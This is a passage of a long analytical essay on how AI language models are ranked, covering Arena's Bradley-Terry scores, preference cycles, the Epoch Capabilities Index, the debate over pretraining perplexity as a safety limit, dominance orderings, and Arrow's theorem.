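Arena also compares some pairs far more often than others, partly because it tends to match models of similar rank. The fitting method therefore divides the weight of each vote by its pair's share of all votes. If Arena compares A with B ten times as often as with C, a vote on A and B counts a tenth as much as a vote on A and C. This makes the scores less dependent on how often each pair was compared, but it also means that a few votes on a rarely tested pair can affect the scores a lot. Arena then shifts all the scores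 so that one reference model has a fixed value. For a long time this was the open model Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* describes the ranking code as open source and commits the site to releasing a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check for cycles. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) analysed 244,978 comparisons among 57 models and report no statistically significant inconsistency on a test devised by the statistician Maurice Kendall. In its usual form, the test compares the number of cycles with the number that coin tosses would produce, so a good result means that the votes are far from random, but some sets of three models could still form cycles.

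The same study looked at sets of three models in which one beat a second and the second beat a third. Bradley-Terry scores kept that order in 77% of cases, more often than any of the three other methods did. Some of the remaining 23% may reflect pairs with very few votes, where luck mostly determined the apparent winner. Together with Tang and colleagues' finding that Arena votes do not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, this is good evidence that one score per model distorts some pairings, though it is not evidence of a cycle among Arena's models.

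### Different users, different rankings

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that Arena's voters disagree systematically. They studied about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models, cast in 116 languages, and fitted separate rankings for different languages and tasks. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average from one language family to another. Grok 4, one of those five, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

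Several of the paper's other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Around 70% of the decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each can be paired with an opposite vote on the same two models. This happens when the more popular model in a pair wins about 65% of the votes, which Bradley-Terry itself predicts for models about 100 Elo points apart. The paper also gives Arena's top model a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth, based on a 50-point gap in May 2026, but a 50-point lead on the Elo scale corresponds to 57%.

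The language rankings also have very wide gaps between models, which Moondra and colleagues interpret as strong agreement within each language. But they fitted a ranking to any group with at least 50 votes, and 50 votes are too few to connect 52 models through a chain of comparisons. A flexible statistical model fitted to so few votes will often produce extreme scores. They also measured each ranking's fit largely on the votes used to create it. Random groups of votes showed smaller gaps, which suggests that language has some real effect, but a test on unseen votes would better measure its size.

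The proposed alternative to a single overall ranking is a small set of rankings. A set covers a vote if at least one of its rankings predicts that vote with enough confidence. Five rankings cover 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. This standard is generous, because any confident ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote, however people voted.

Different groups of users probably rank the models differently, which makes a Condorcet paradox possible. To find a cycle, someone would have to show that the majority across all users prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, with enough votes on each pair. Even then, it would be hard to tell disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person, because the public data do not identify voters.

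### Other ways a leaderboard can go wrong

A few votes can change a ranking even when the preferences contain no cycle. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote influenced the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes (0.003%) changed the top-ranked model.

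The top two models were GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview, successive versions of the same system. The 1106 version, in second place, had lost one vote to Vicuna-13b, ranked 43rd, and another to a model ranked 45th. Removing those two votes moved it into first place.

This was a search for the worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never have had that effect. Two votes were enough because the two models were nearly tied. Professional basketball ratings were about as fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the leading team. On the expert-judged version of MT-Bench, which compares only six models on carefully written questions, changing the leading model took the removal of 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%.

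A cycle can be much more robust than a rank. If model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 600 of 1,000 votes, someone would have to remove 200 of the winner's votes from one pairing to produce a tie. Collecting more votes would eventually show which of two nearly equal models is ahead, but it would only strengthen the evidence for a real cycle.

Selective testing is a separate problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) accused Arena of letting some developers test models privately and publish only the best scores, and of giving developers unequal access to its data. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 Elo points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Arena disputed several of the paper's factual claims, including the share of open models, which it put at 40.9% rather than 8.8%.

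Luck inflates the top score even without deliberate selection, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that on 12 of the 14 benchmarks it examined, the data could not distinguish the leader from at least one other model.

Bias can produce a ranking that is consistent but wrong. A fixed bonus for long or well-formatted answers adds to a model's score, so tests of transitivity don't detect it. When Arena adjusted its scores for the length and formatting of answers, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Awuni and colleagues found a similar bonus among model judges, which favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

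### Wide gaps in quality

Defenders of leaderboards can reply that these inconsistencies concern models of similar quality and that the order is stable across wide gaps, and much of the evidence supports them. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself about half as often on models far apart in quality as on three of similar quality. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters*, earlier studies found that model judges and people disagree mostly on close pairs, where people also disagree with one another.

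There is also a mathematical reason for this when each voter is consistent. If 90% of users prefer A to C, the 200% limit leaves only 110% for the other two steps of a cycle, C over B and B over A. Each step needs more than 50%, so both majorities would have to be narrow, about 55% each. If everyone prefers A to C, no cycle can contain that step. The limit does not apply to cycles like KataGo's, which don't come from differences in taste.

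The reply helps much less in deciding which of the leading models is best. If Arena's top fifty models really were within 50 points of one another in May 2026, the Bradley-Terry model would predict a win rate of at most 57% for any one of them against another.

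## Ranking models by a single number

A ranking by a single score cannot contain a cycle. If one model scores 154, a second 152 and a third 150, the first must rank above the third. This would be true even if the score were the number of letters in a model's name, so a consistent order is no evidence that a score measures ability. The useful test is whether models with higher scores do better at the things people care about.

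The two main candidates for such a number are a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, and pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. In November and December 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how far limits on AI development can be based on pretraining loss.

### What benchmark scores have in common

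The case for one scale is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares this with human intelligence tests. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the rest, even when the tests are as different as reaction time and general knowledge. Psychologists summarise what the results share as a single general factor. Lewis finds much the same pattern in AI models' benchmark results.

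Statisticians can measure how strong such a pattern is with principal component analysis. They calculate the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, and the share of the total variation it explains. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses this component as a general measure of capability. One of its methods predicts the component from a model's release date or training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), then predicts benchmark scores from the component.

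Even when a general factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores, a model with less general ability can still outscore one with more. Suppose the factor explains 80% of the variation on each benchmark, and scores roughly follow a bell curve. If we pick two models at random, the one with more general ability will do better on a given benchmark about 85% of the time.

That figure also depends on which models are in the sample. Models from 2022 to 2026 differ hugely in general ability, while the leading models of a single year differ much less, though their particular strengths may vary just as much. If the spread in general ability shrinks to a third and nothing else changes, the general factor's share drops from 80% to 31%, and the generally stronger model does better on a given benchmark only 69% of the time. Safety rules mostly concern the leading models, so a share calculated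 from all models can make a single scale look more dependable than it is for that group.

Small samples can mislead in the same direction. For the eight models that played all three games in Game Arena, the first component explains 59% of the variation in results. This is weak evidence of a general factor, because eight models with unrelated scores in three games would typically give a little over 50%. The correlation between chess and poker results is only 0.08 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between poker and Werewolf is 0.58, but it disappears without GPT-5 mini, which finished last in both.

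### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known capability index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that the index is needed because no single benchmark can track progress over many years. Benchmarks saturate, and at the low end a bad model and a terrible one may both score 0%. Because models improve so fast, each benchmark is informative for only a short time.

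The solution is item response theory, a statistical method that test designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. Each model gets one capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a benchmark as the opponent and a slope added. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores.

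The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model X has taken only benchmark 1 and scored 73%, and model Y has taken only benchmark 2 and scored 50%. A third model has taken both, scoring 50% on the first and 27% on the second. If both slopes are 1, the third model's scores imply that benchmark 2 is one unit harder than benchmark 1. X's capability is one unit above the difficulty of benchmark 1, and Y's capability equals the difficulty of benchmark 2, so X and Y are equally capable. Inferring the result of an unplayed match from a common opponent relies on the same reasoning and can fail for the same reason.

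The formula also predicts that a more capable model will score higher on every benchmark. If model A scores higher than model B on mathematics but lower on coding, part of that pattern counts as error in the fit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that describing a model's capabilities with a single number is "over-simplified".

The index was fitted to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Lewis notes that this is far less data than a designer of human ability tests would have, who may draw on hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people. Most of the models have also been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

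### Scores, uncertainty and a rough check

The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Elo ratings. GPT-5 originally scored 2.7, but Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. The table shows Epoch AI's December 2025 scores, with uncertainty intervals, for ten of the models in Game Arena.

| Model | Index | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |
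| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.9 | 149.8–156.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0–157.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.6–152.6 |
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | 144.6–150.0 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 143.9–148.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 143.1–148.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 144.6 | 141.4–146.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 144.2 | 141.3–146.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 136.0–142.2 |

The intervals of the first four models all overlap, so their order is uncertain. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 is clearer. These scores are now a year old, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

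We can use the Game Arena results to check roughly whether the index predicts anything beyond benchmarks. For each pair of models, we check whether the one with the higher index score also did better in the game.

| Game | Pairs of models | Pairs in the same order as the index |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 21 | 20 |
| Chess | 45 | 37 |
| Poker | 36 | 21 |

Guessing would get about half of the pairs right. The index does extremely well on Werewolf, a game of persuasion and deduction, and fairly well on chess. On poker, which also requires reasoning about other players, it does little better than guessing. The exact counts matter less than this contrast, because there were only ten models and they may have run with different settings in the two sets of tests.

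### The choice of benchmarks

A capability index can only be as broad as its benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without making it better in general, and that benchmarks rarely capture the complexity of real work. Even with perfect benchmarks, someone has to decide how many should test mathematics, coding, vision or writing, and Lewis points out that there is no correct way to weight them. If Epoch AI added several difficult coding benchmarks to its index, a model unusually good at coding would probably rise.

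The balance may also change over time. Benchmark designers want tests that separate the best current models, so they tend to build tests of whatever those models are learning to do. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year since then. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

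Another explanation, from Lewis, is that some of the acceleration could come from the benchmarks, if the newer ones measure exactly what reasoning models are good at. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared from 2024. Their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks, so a small improvement in ability produces a larger rise in score.

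Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a benchmark with a shallower slope. A time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Lewis argues that METR's tasks have a similar change in slope between short and longer tasks, so METR's result may not independently confirm the acceleration. He calls the evidence for his explanation far from conclusive. His explanation is still a reason to be cautious about ranking an older all-round model against a newer one that specializes in reasoning, because their order may depend on the mix of benchmarks.

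### Distances and order

Lewis's main argument concerns the distances between scores, not the order of models. Celsius is an interval scale, meaning that a one-degree rise is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. He argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it makes no sense to say the first person is 50% better.

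The distances between models in the Epoch index come from its logistic formula. With a slope of 1, the formula counts a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 73% as another. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores just as well, and would space the models differently but hardly change their overall order. Lewis reports a correlation of about 0.97 between models' index scores and their ranks, so replacing every score with a rank would change little.

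Claude Opus 4.6 has a longer time horizon than Claude Opus 4.5, at 719 minutes compared with 293, but the size of its lead depends on the scale used. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling as an equal step, it is only about 1.3 doublings.

Elo ratings come closer to measuring real distances. Lewis notes that the underlying Bradley-Terry strengths have a true zero and meaningful ratios, because doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. This holds only if the Bradley-Terry model fits the data. But the distances describe the odds of winning, so a model that beats another on a coding test 99.9% of the time, or with odds of about 1,000 to one, isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at coding.

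Lewis thinks claims about order are much safer. A higher score is evidence of greater ability as long as the score and the ability are positively correlated, although a weak correlation makes it weak evidence. So his argument doesn't undermine a rule that applies to any model scoring above an existing one, but it does undermine a rule about models that are "substantially" more capable, because someone has to say how large a gap is substantial.

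The two problems are not completely separate, however, because distances can affect order when someone combines several benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 50% on one benchmark and 90% on another, while model B scores 70% and 75%. B has the higher average, 72.5% against 70%. But if we convert the scores to log-odds before averaging, A is ahead, 1.10 to 0.97. The conversion preserves the order on each benchmark, but it treats the step from 75% to 90% as larger than the step from 50% to 70%, and there is no neutral way to decide which step is really larger.

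If A were at least as good as B on both benchmarks and better on one, no rescaling of this kind could put B ahead. The next section covers how often pairs of AI models meet that condition.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

Pretraining loss avoids the problem of combining benchmarks because it measures one task, predicting text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so a lower loss is better. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

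In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing AI developers and setting safety standards. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that the many techniques developers apply afterwards mostly harness it. He also published OpenAI's figures, though companies usually keep theirs secret.

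The table gives three of the figures, from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each figure into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

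Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%. He wants developers to agree on limits and promise not to cross each one until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea a week later and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

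Perplexity has some advantages as a measure of capability. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it does not hit a ceiling the way a typical benchmark does. Regulators could limit training compute instead, but perplexity better reflects improvements in training methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, the same capability would take about a thirty-sixth of the compute after two years, so a fixed compute limit would allow much more capable models.

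### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki calls for limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" rather than on perplexity alone, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He also acknowledges that written reasoning can greatly improve a model's answers but does not lower its perplexity. OpenAI admits that its test used only a small amount of text, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

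Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the text came from OpenAI's own code. Using text that the models have not seen in training makes the test fairer, but a model's ability to predict one company's code may not reflect its knowledge of other subjects, such as biology. Choosing a text therefore raises the same difficulty as choosing benchmarks for an index.

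Average loss is also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 225. Another model divides it into 225 longer tokens and has the same total loss, so its average is 1.00 even though it predicts the passage equally well. The difference of 0.10 is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but developers would still need to agree on a text.

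Progress looks very different in OpenAI's figures than in the Epoch index. thezvi observes that pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The index rose from 126 to 152 over the same period. Cotra and Denain find that log-perplexity fell by only about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast. The index began rising faster in 2024. Anyone who tracked only log-perplexity would have missed most of the progress that came from reinforcement learning and reasoning.

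### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's data and responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

He first objects that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows the examples from Kaplan's article that Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch index from internal and public benchmarks, so the last column adds Epoch AI's scores for comparison.

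| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Similar for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Similar | 133 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
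| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Similar | 140 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

(Epoch AI lists Claude 3.6 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its GPT-4o score is for the May 2024 version.)

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because Epoch AI's intervals for the two models do not overlap. It also does not depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks, because the two versions of the index never differ by much more than two points on these seven models.

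The Sonnet example is a little weaker. The difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet is within Epoch AI's margin of error, though the rise to 3.7 is not. Epoch AI's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also comes from a setting that allowed up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, so some of the rise may come from the extra reasoning. This supports Kaplan's point, since loss does not capture that benefit either.

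Loss still predicts the order of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model. Kaplan thinks a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on its capability but not an upper one. If he is right, a low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss is poor evidence that it is safe to ignore. Setting a safety limit requires evidence that a model is safe to ignore at least as much as evidence that it is capable.

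The second objection is that developers could manipulate the measure. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) describes Kaplan's concern that changes to the training process or the test format could move the number. A developer close to a limit might then get a better result without making its model less capable. Developers can also manipulate index scores by choosing which settings to test, so this objection counts against relying on any one number that a company measures for itself.

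Kaplan's third objection is that a limit only on pretraining might encourage developers to build smaller pretrained models and improve them with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Capabilities might therefore keep rising even if the limit held.

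Kaplan supports sharing loss data but wants to track three other things. According to Faisal, the first is a measure of capability after all training, such as the Epoch index. The second is a direct test of whether a model can evade safety monitoring, and the third is a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also wants external auditors inside the laboratories, because outsiders cannot test models that companies keep for internal use.

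Pachocki also wanted other measurements alongside perplexity, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Kaplan's evidence clearly shows that loss can rank two models in the wrong order if the aim is to limit what finished models can do. It does not establish whether the index ranks them correctly for any particular danger. Kaplan's tests of how well models evade monitors and speed up research are more relevant to that question, because they directly measure two of the abilities that worry him.

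## Whether "more capable than" is one ordering

A limit based on pretraining loss or on a capability index presupposes that models have an order of capability for the number to track. Cycles suggest a short argument that they have none:

1. Head-to-head results sometimes form cycles.
2. Being more capable than an opponent consists in beating it.
3. Therefore "more capable than" is not an ordering.

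The conclusion follows from the premises because an ordering has to be transitive. A leaderboard's ordering also has to be complete, meaning that for any two models, either one is ahead or they are equal. A cycle violates transitivity, but completeness can fail without a cycle if two models have such different strengths that neither is ahead overall, but they aren't equal either. The argument above concerns only transitivity, but among current language models there is far more evidence that completeness fails than that transitivity does.

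The first premise is true of Go, where the adversarial program beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices and novices beat the adversarial program, all by wide margins. There is much less evidence for language models, and the one large test, which used Game Arena's Werewolf results, found no cycle. But one genuine cycle is enough to establish the premise, so the argument depends on whether capability consists in winning.

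### Winning and being better

The strongest objection to the second premise is that the adversary beats KataGo without being better at Go. Wang and colleagues say that their programs "do not win by playing Go well". The attack also works, without further training, against other superhuman Go programs, but the adversary loses to beginners, so hardly anyone would call it a stronger player than KataGo.

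A defender of the premise can reply that under the rules of Go, only the result counts. To say that the adversary plays badly, we need a standard other than the result of this game, and the natural one is its record against other opponents. We could then define ability at Go as the average win rate against a stated pool of opponents. Like any single score, this average cannot produce a cycle.

But the order now depends on the pool. Suppose the pool contains only novices and programs as vulnerable as KataGo. KataGo beats every novice and wins half its games against the programs, while the adversary loses to every novice and wins 97% of its games against the programs. KataGo has the higher average until the programs make up about 68% of the pool, after which the adversary's average is higher. KataGo ranks far above the adversary in a pool of ordinary players, which matches what people usually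 mean by being good at Go, but the rules of the game don't specify that pool.

So the argument fails for general ability, because its second premise is false there. It succeeds for the narrower question of which system would win if the two met, which is sometimes the question that matters, for instance when one system has to defend against the other. Part of the difficulty is that the concept of a capability is unsettled. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin point out that capability evaluation has grown quickly, with support from regulators, but hardly anyone has examined what it means to say that a model can do something.

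### When one model dominates another

One way to avoid choosing a pool or a set of weights is to rank one model above another only if it dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every measured ability and better on at least one. Here, two models are incomparable if their scores differ and neither dominates the other, though some further judgement might still rank them.

Dominance is always transitive. If A is at least as good as B on every ability, and B is at least as good as C on every ability, then A is at least as good as C on every ability. A is also strictly better than C on any ability where A is strictly better than B or B is strictly better than C. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) gives a short proof of this and uses it to show that any finite group of models contains at least one that no other model in the group dominates.

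Dominance leaves many pairs of models unranked. If abilities were unrelated, one model would dominate the other in 25% of pairs when three abilities are tested, and in only 0.2% when ten are. Real abilities tend to be correlated, so the true shares are higher, but testing another ability can never make two incomparable models comparable. It can only make a ranked pair incomparable or rank a pair that had tied.

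We can do our own calculation of how this works out for the eight models that played all three games in Game Arena, using the chess ratings, poker winnings and Werewolf ratings that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published.

| Model | Models it dominates |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5 mini |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5 mini |
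| Grok 4 | GPT-5 mini |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5 mini |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None |
| GPT-5 mini | None |

That puts 12 of the 28 pairs in order and leaves 16 incomparable. No model dominates GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3 Flash.

These counts use the published scores without allowing for their uncertainty, and some of the gaps are small. In seven of the 12 ordered pairs, the two models' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in any of the three games. In 13 of the 16 incomparable pairs, each model leads in at least one game where the intervals do not overlap. So incomparability is, if anything, better established than dominance. Dominance also depends on how one measures each ability. Gemini 3 Pro would not dominate GPT-5 mini if poker were scored by their direct matches, most of which GPT-5 mini won.

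### Newer models, and the trouble with ties

Researchers have begun to use dominance to compare current models. *PerfArena* (2026) compares 13 models by the speed, energy use and memory use of the code they write, on the grounds that phones and data centres have different needs and no single score would be fair to both. GPT-6 Astra dominates ten of the other 12 models on one of the paper's two sets of programming tasks, and 11 on the other. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) applies a similar test to votes on models' answers. It drops a model only if another scores higher in all three of code, mathematics and following instructions, which leaves three models.

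*PerfArena* treats a difference as a tie unless a statistical test finds it significant. This stops noise from deciding the result, but it can also let a single measurement decide it. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra dominates Claude Opus 5.5 through memory use alone, and only five of the 78 pairs of models differ significantly in memory use.

The rule also no longer guarantees transitivity, which is a less obvious drawback. Suppose three models have the following scores, and a difference of one point is too small to count.

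| Model | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A is clearly better than B on the first ability, and the other two count as ties, so A dominates B. In the same way B dominates C and C dominates A. *Beyond Leaderboards* avoids the problem by computing dominance from the exact scores and reporting the uncertainty separately. (The next section explains how differences that are too small to count can add up.)

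If neither of two models is more capable than the other, it doesn't follow that they are equally capable. Gemini 3 Pro is far ahead of GPT-5.2 at chess and far behind it at poker. A version of Gemini 3 Pro that was ten rating points better at chess and otherwise unchanged would be better than the present one. If the present one were exactly equal to GPT-5.2, the new version would therefore have to be better than GPT-5.2. But ten points at chess don't seem enough to make it so. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses cases with this structure to argue that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, a relation she calls being "on a par".

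### How incomparable models can form a cycle

Incomparability can become a cycle if an evaluator insists on a winner for every pair and decides it by a majority of abilities.

| Model | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Model A beats model B on the first two abilities, B beats C on the first and third, and C beats A on the second and third. This is the Condorcet paradox with abilities in place of voters. The loop comes entirely from the majority rule, because each model's scores are fixed and each ability on its own gives a consistent ranking.

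Three models can form such a cycle only if none of them dominates another. If A dominated B, A would lead C on every ability where B does, so if B had a majority over C, A would too. In Game Arena, one model dominates another in 46 of the 56 possible sets of three, and none of the other ten forms a cycle. Three unrelated rankings of eight models would produce about three cycles on average, so the absence of cycles is mild evidence that the games have something in common.

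Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for cycles in HELM MMLU and found one in the formal logic results. HELM MMLU records how 23 language models from around 2023 and 2024 did on exam questions in 57 subjects, how long they took, and how much text they produced.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
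| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and shorter answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This criterion was easy to meet, because a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle on any three of six metrics, which allows roughly 30,000 combinations per subject. In a separate analysis with fixed groups of models, the majority order was transitive in 80% of cases with nine models and three metrics, compared with 14% for random rankings.

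The result depended mostly on the choice of metrics. With three measures of accuracy, the majority order was transitive every time. With one measure of accuracy plus time and length, it was transitive 81% of the time. I think this is weak evidence about capability in either direction. Speed and brevity are useful, but answering slowly does not make a model less able to answer. The accuracy measures differ only in how strictly they match the wording of the expected answer, so it would be surprising if they produced cycles. A better test would combine clearly different abilities, as Game Arena does, and include many more than three of them.

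### Conditions that rule out majority cycles

Gordienko and colleagues also examine three conditions, each of which is enough to guarantee a transitive majority order.

- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models fit along a line so that each metric has a favourite spot and likes models less the further they are from it on either side. For three models, this just means that at least one of them never comes last. In the formal logic example each model comes last once, so the condition fails.
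- **Group-separable rankings.** Within any set of three or more models, all the metrics agree that some group belongs entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Nearly identical rankings.** Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two guarantees require an odd number of metrics. On questions about human ageing, GPT-4's November 2023 version was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and GPT-4's June 2023 version was the briefest. The June version never came last, so the rankings are single-peaked, and it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics. Pairwise comparisons can therefore produce a consistent order even when a different model leads on each metric.

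Results can fail all three conditions without containing a cycle. In results for seven older machine-learning methods on 80 datasets, only four datasets met any of the conditions, but 40 had a transitive majority order and another 21 had one method that beat all the others. For the remaining cases, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. This produced a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19 datasets. A shortlist represents such results more accurately than a full ranking because it identifies the models in contention without imposing an unsupported order on them.

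### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

Majority voting is only one rule, so it is natural to look for a better one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that limits how far this search can succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states it for people choosing among alternatives, but abilities can take the place of people and models the place of alternatives. With at least three models and at least two abilities, no rule that works from rankings alone can meet all of these conditions:

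- It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive order, in which ties are allowed.
- If A ranks above B on every ability, A ranks above B in the result.
- No single ability always gets its way.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each ability ranks A against B.

Majority voting fails the second condition. Averaging each model's ranks never produces a cycle, but it fails the last condition. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from world history, where Claude 3 Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude 3 Opus dropped a place in the speed ranking. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair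 of other models.

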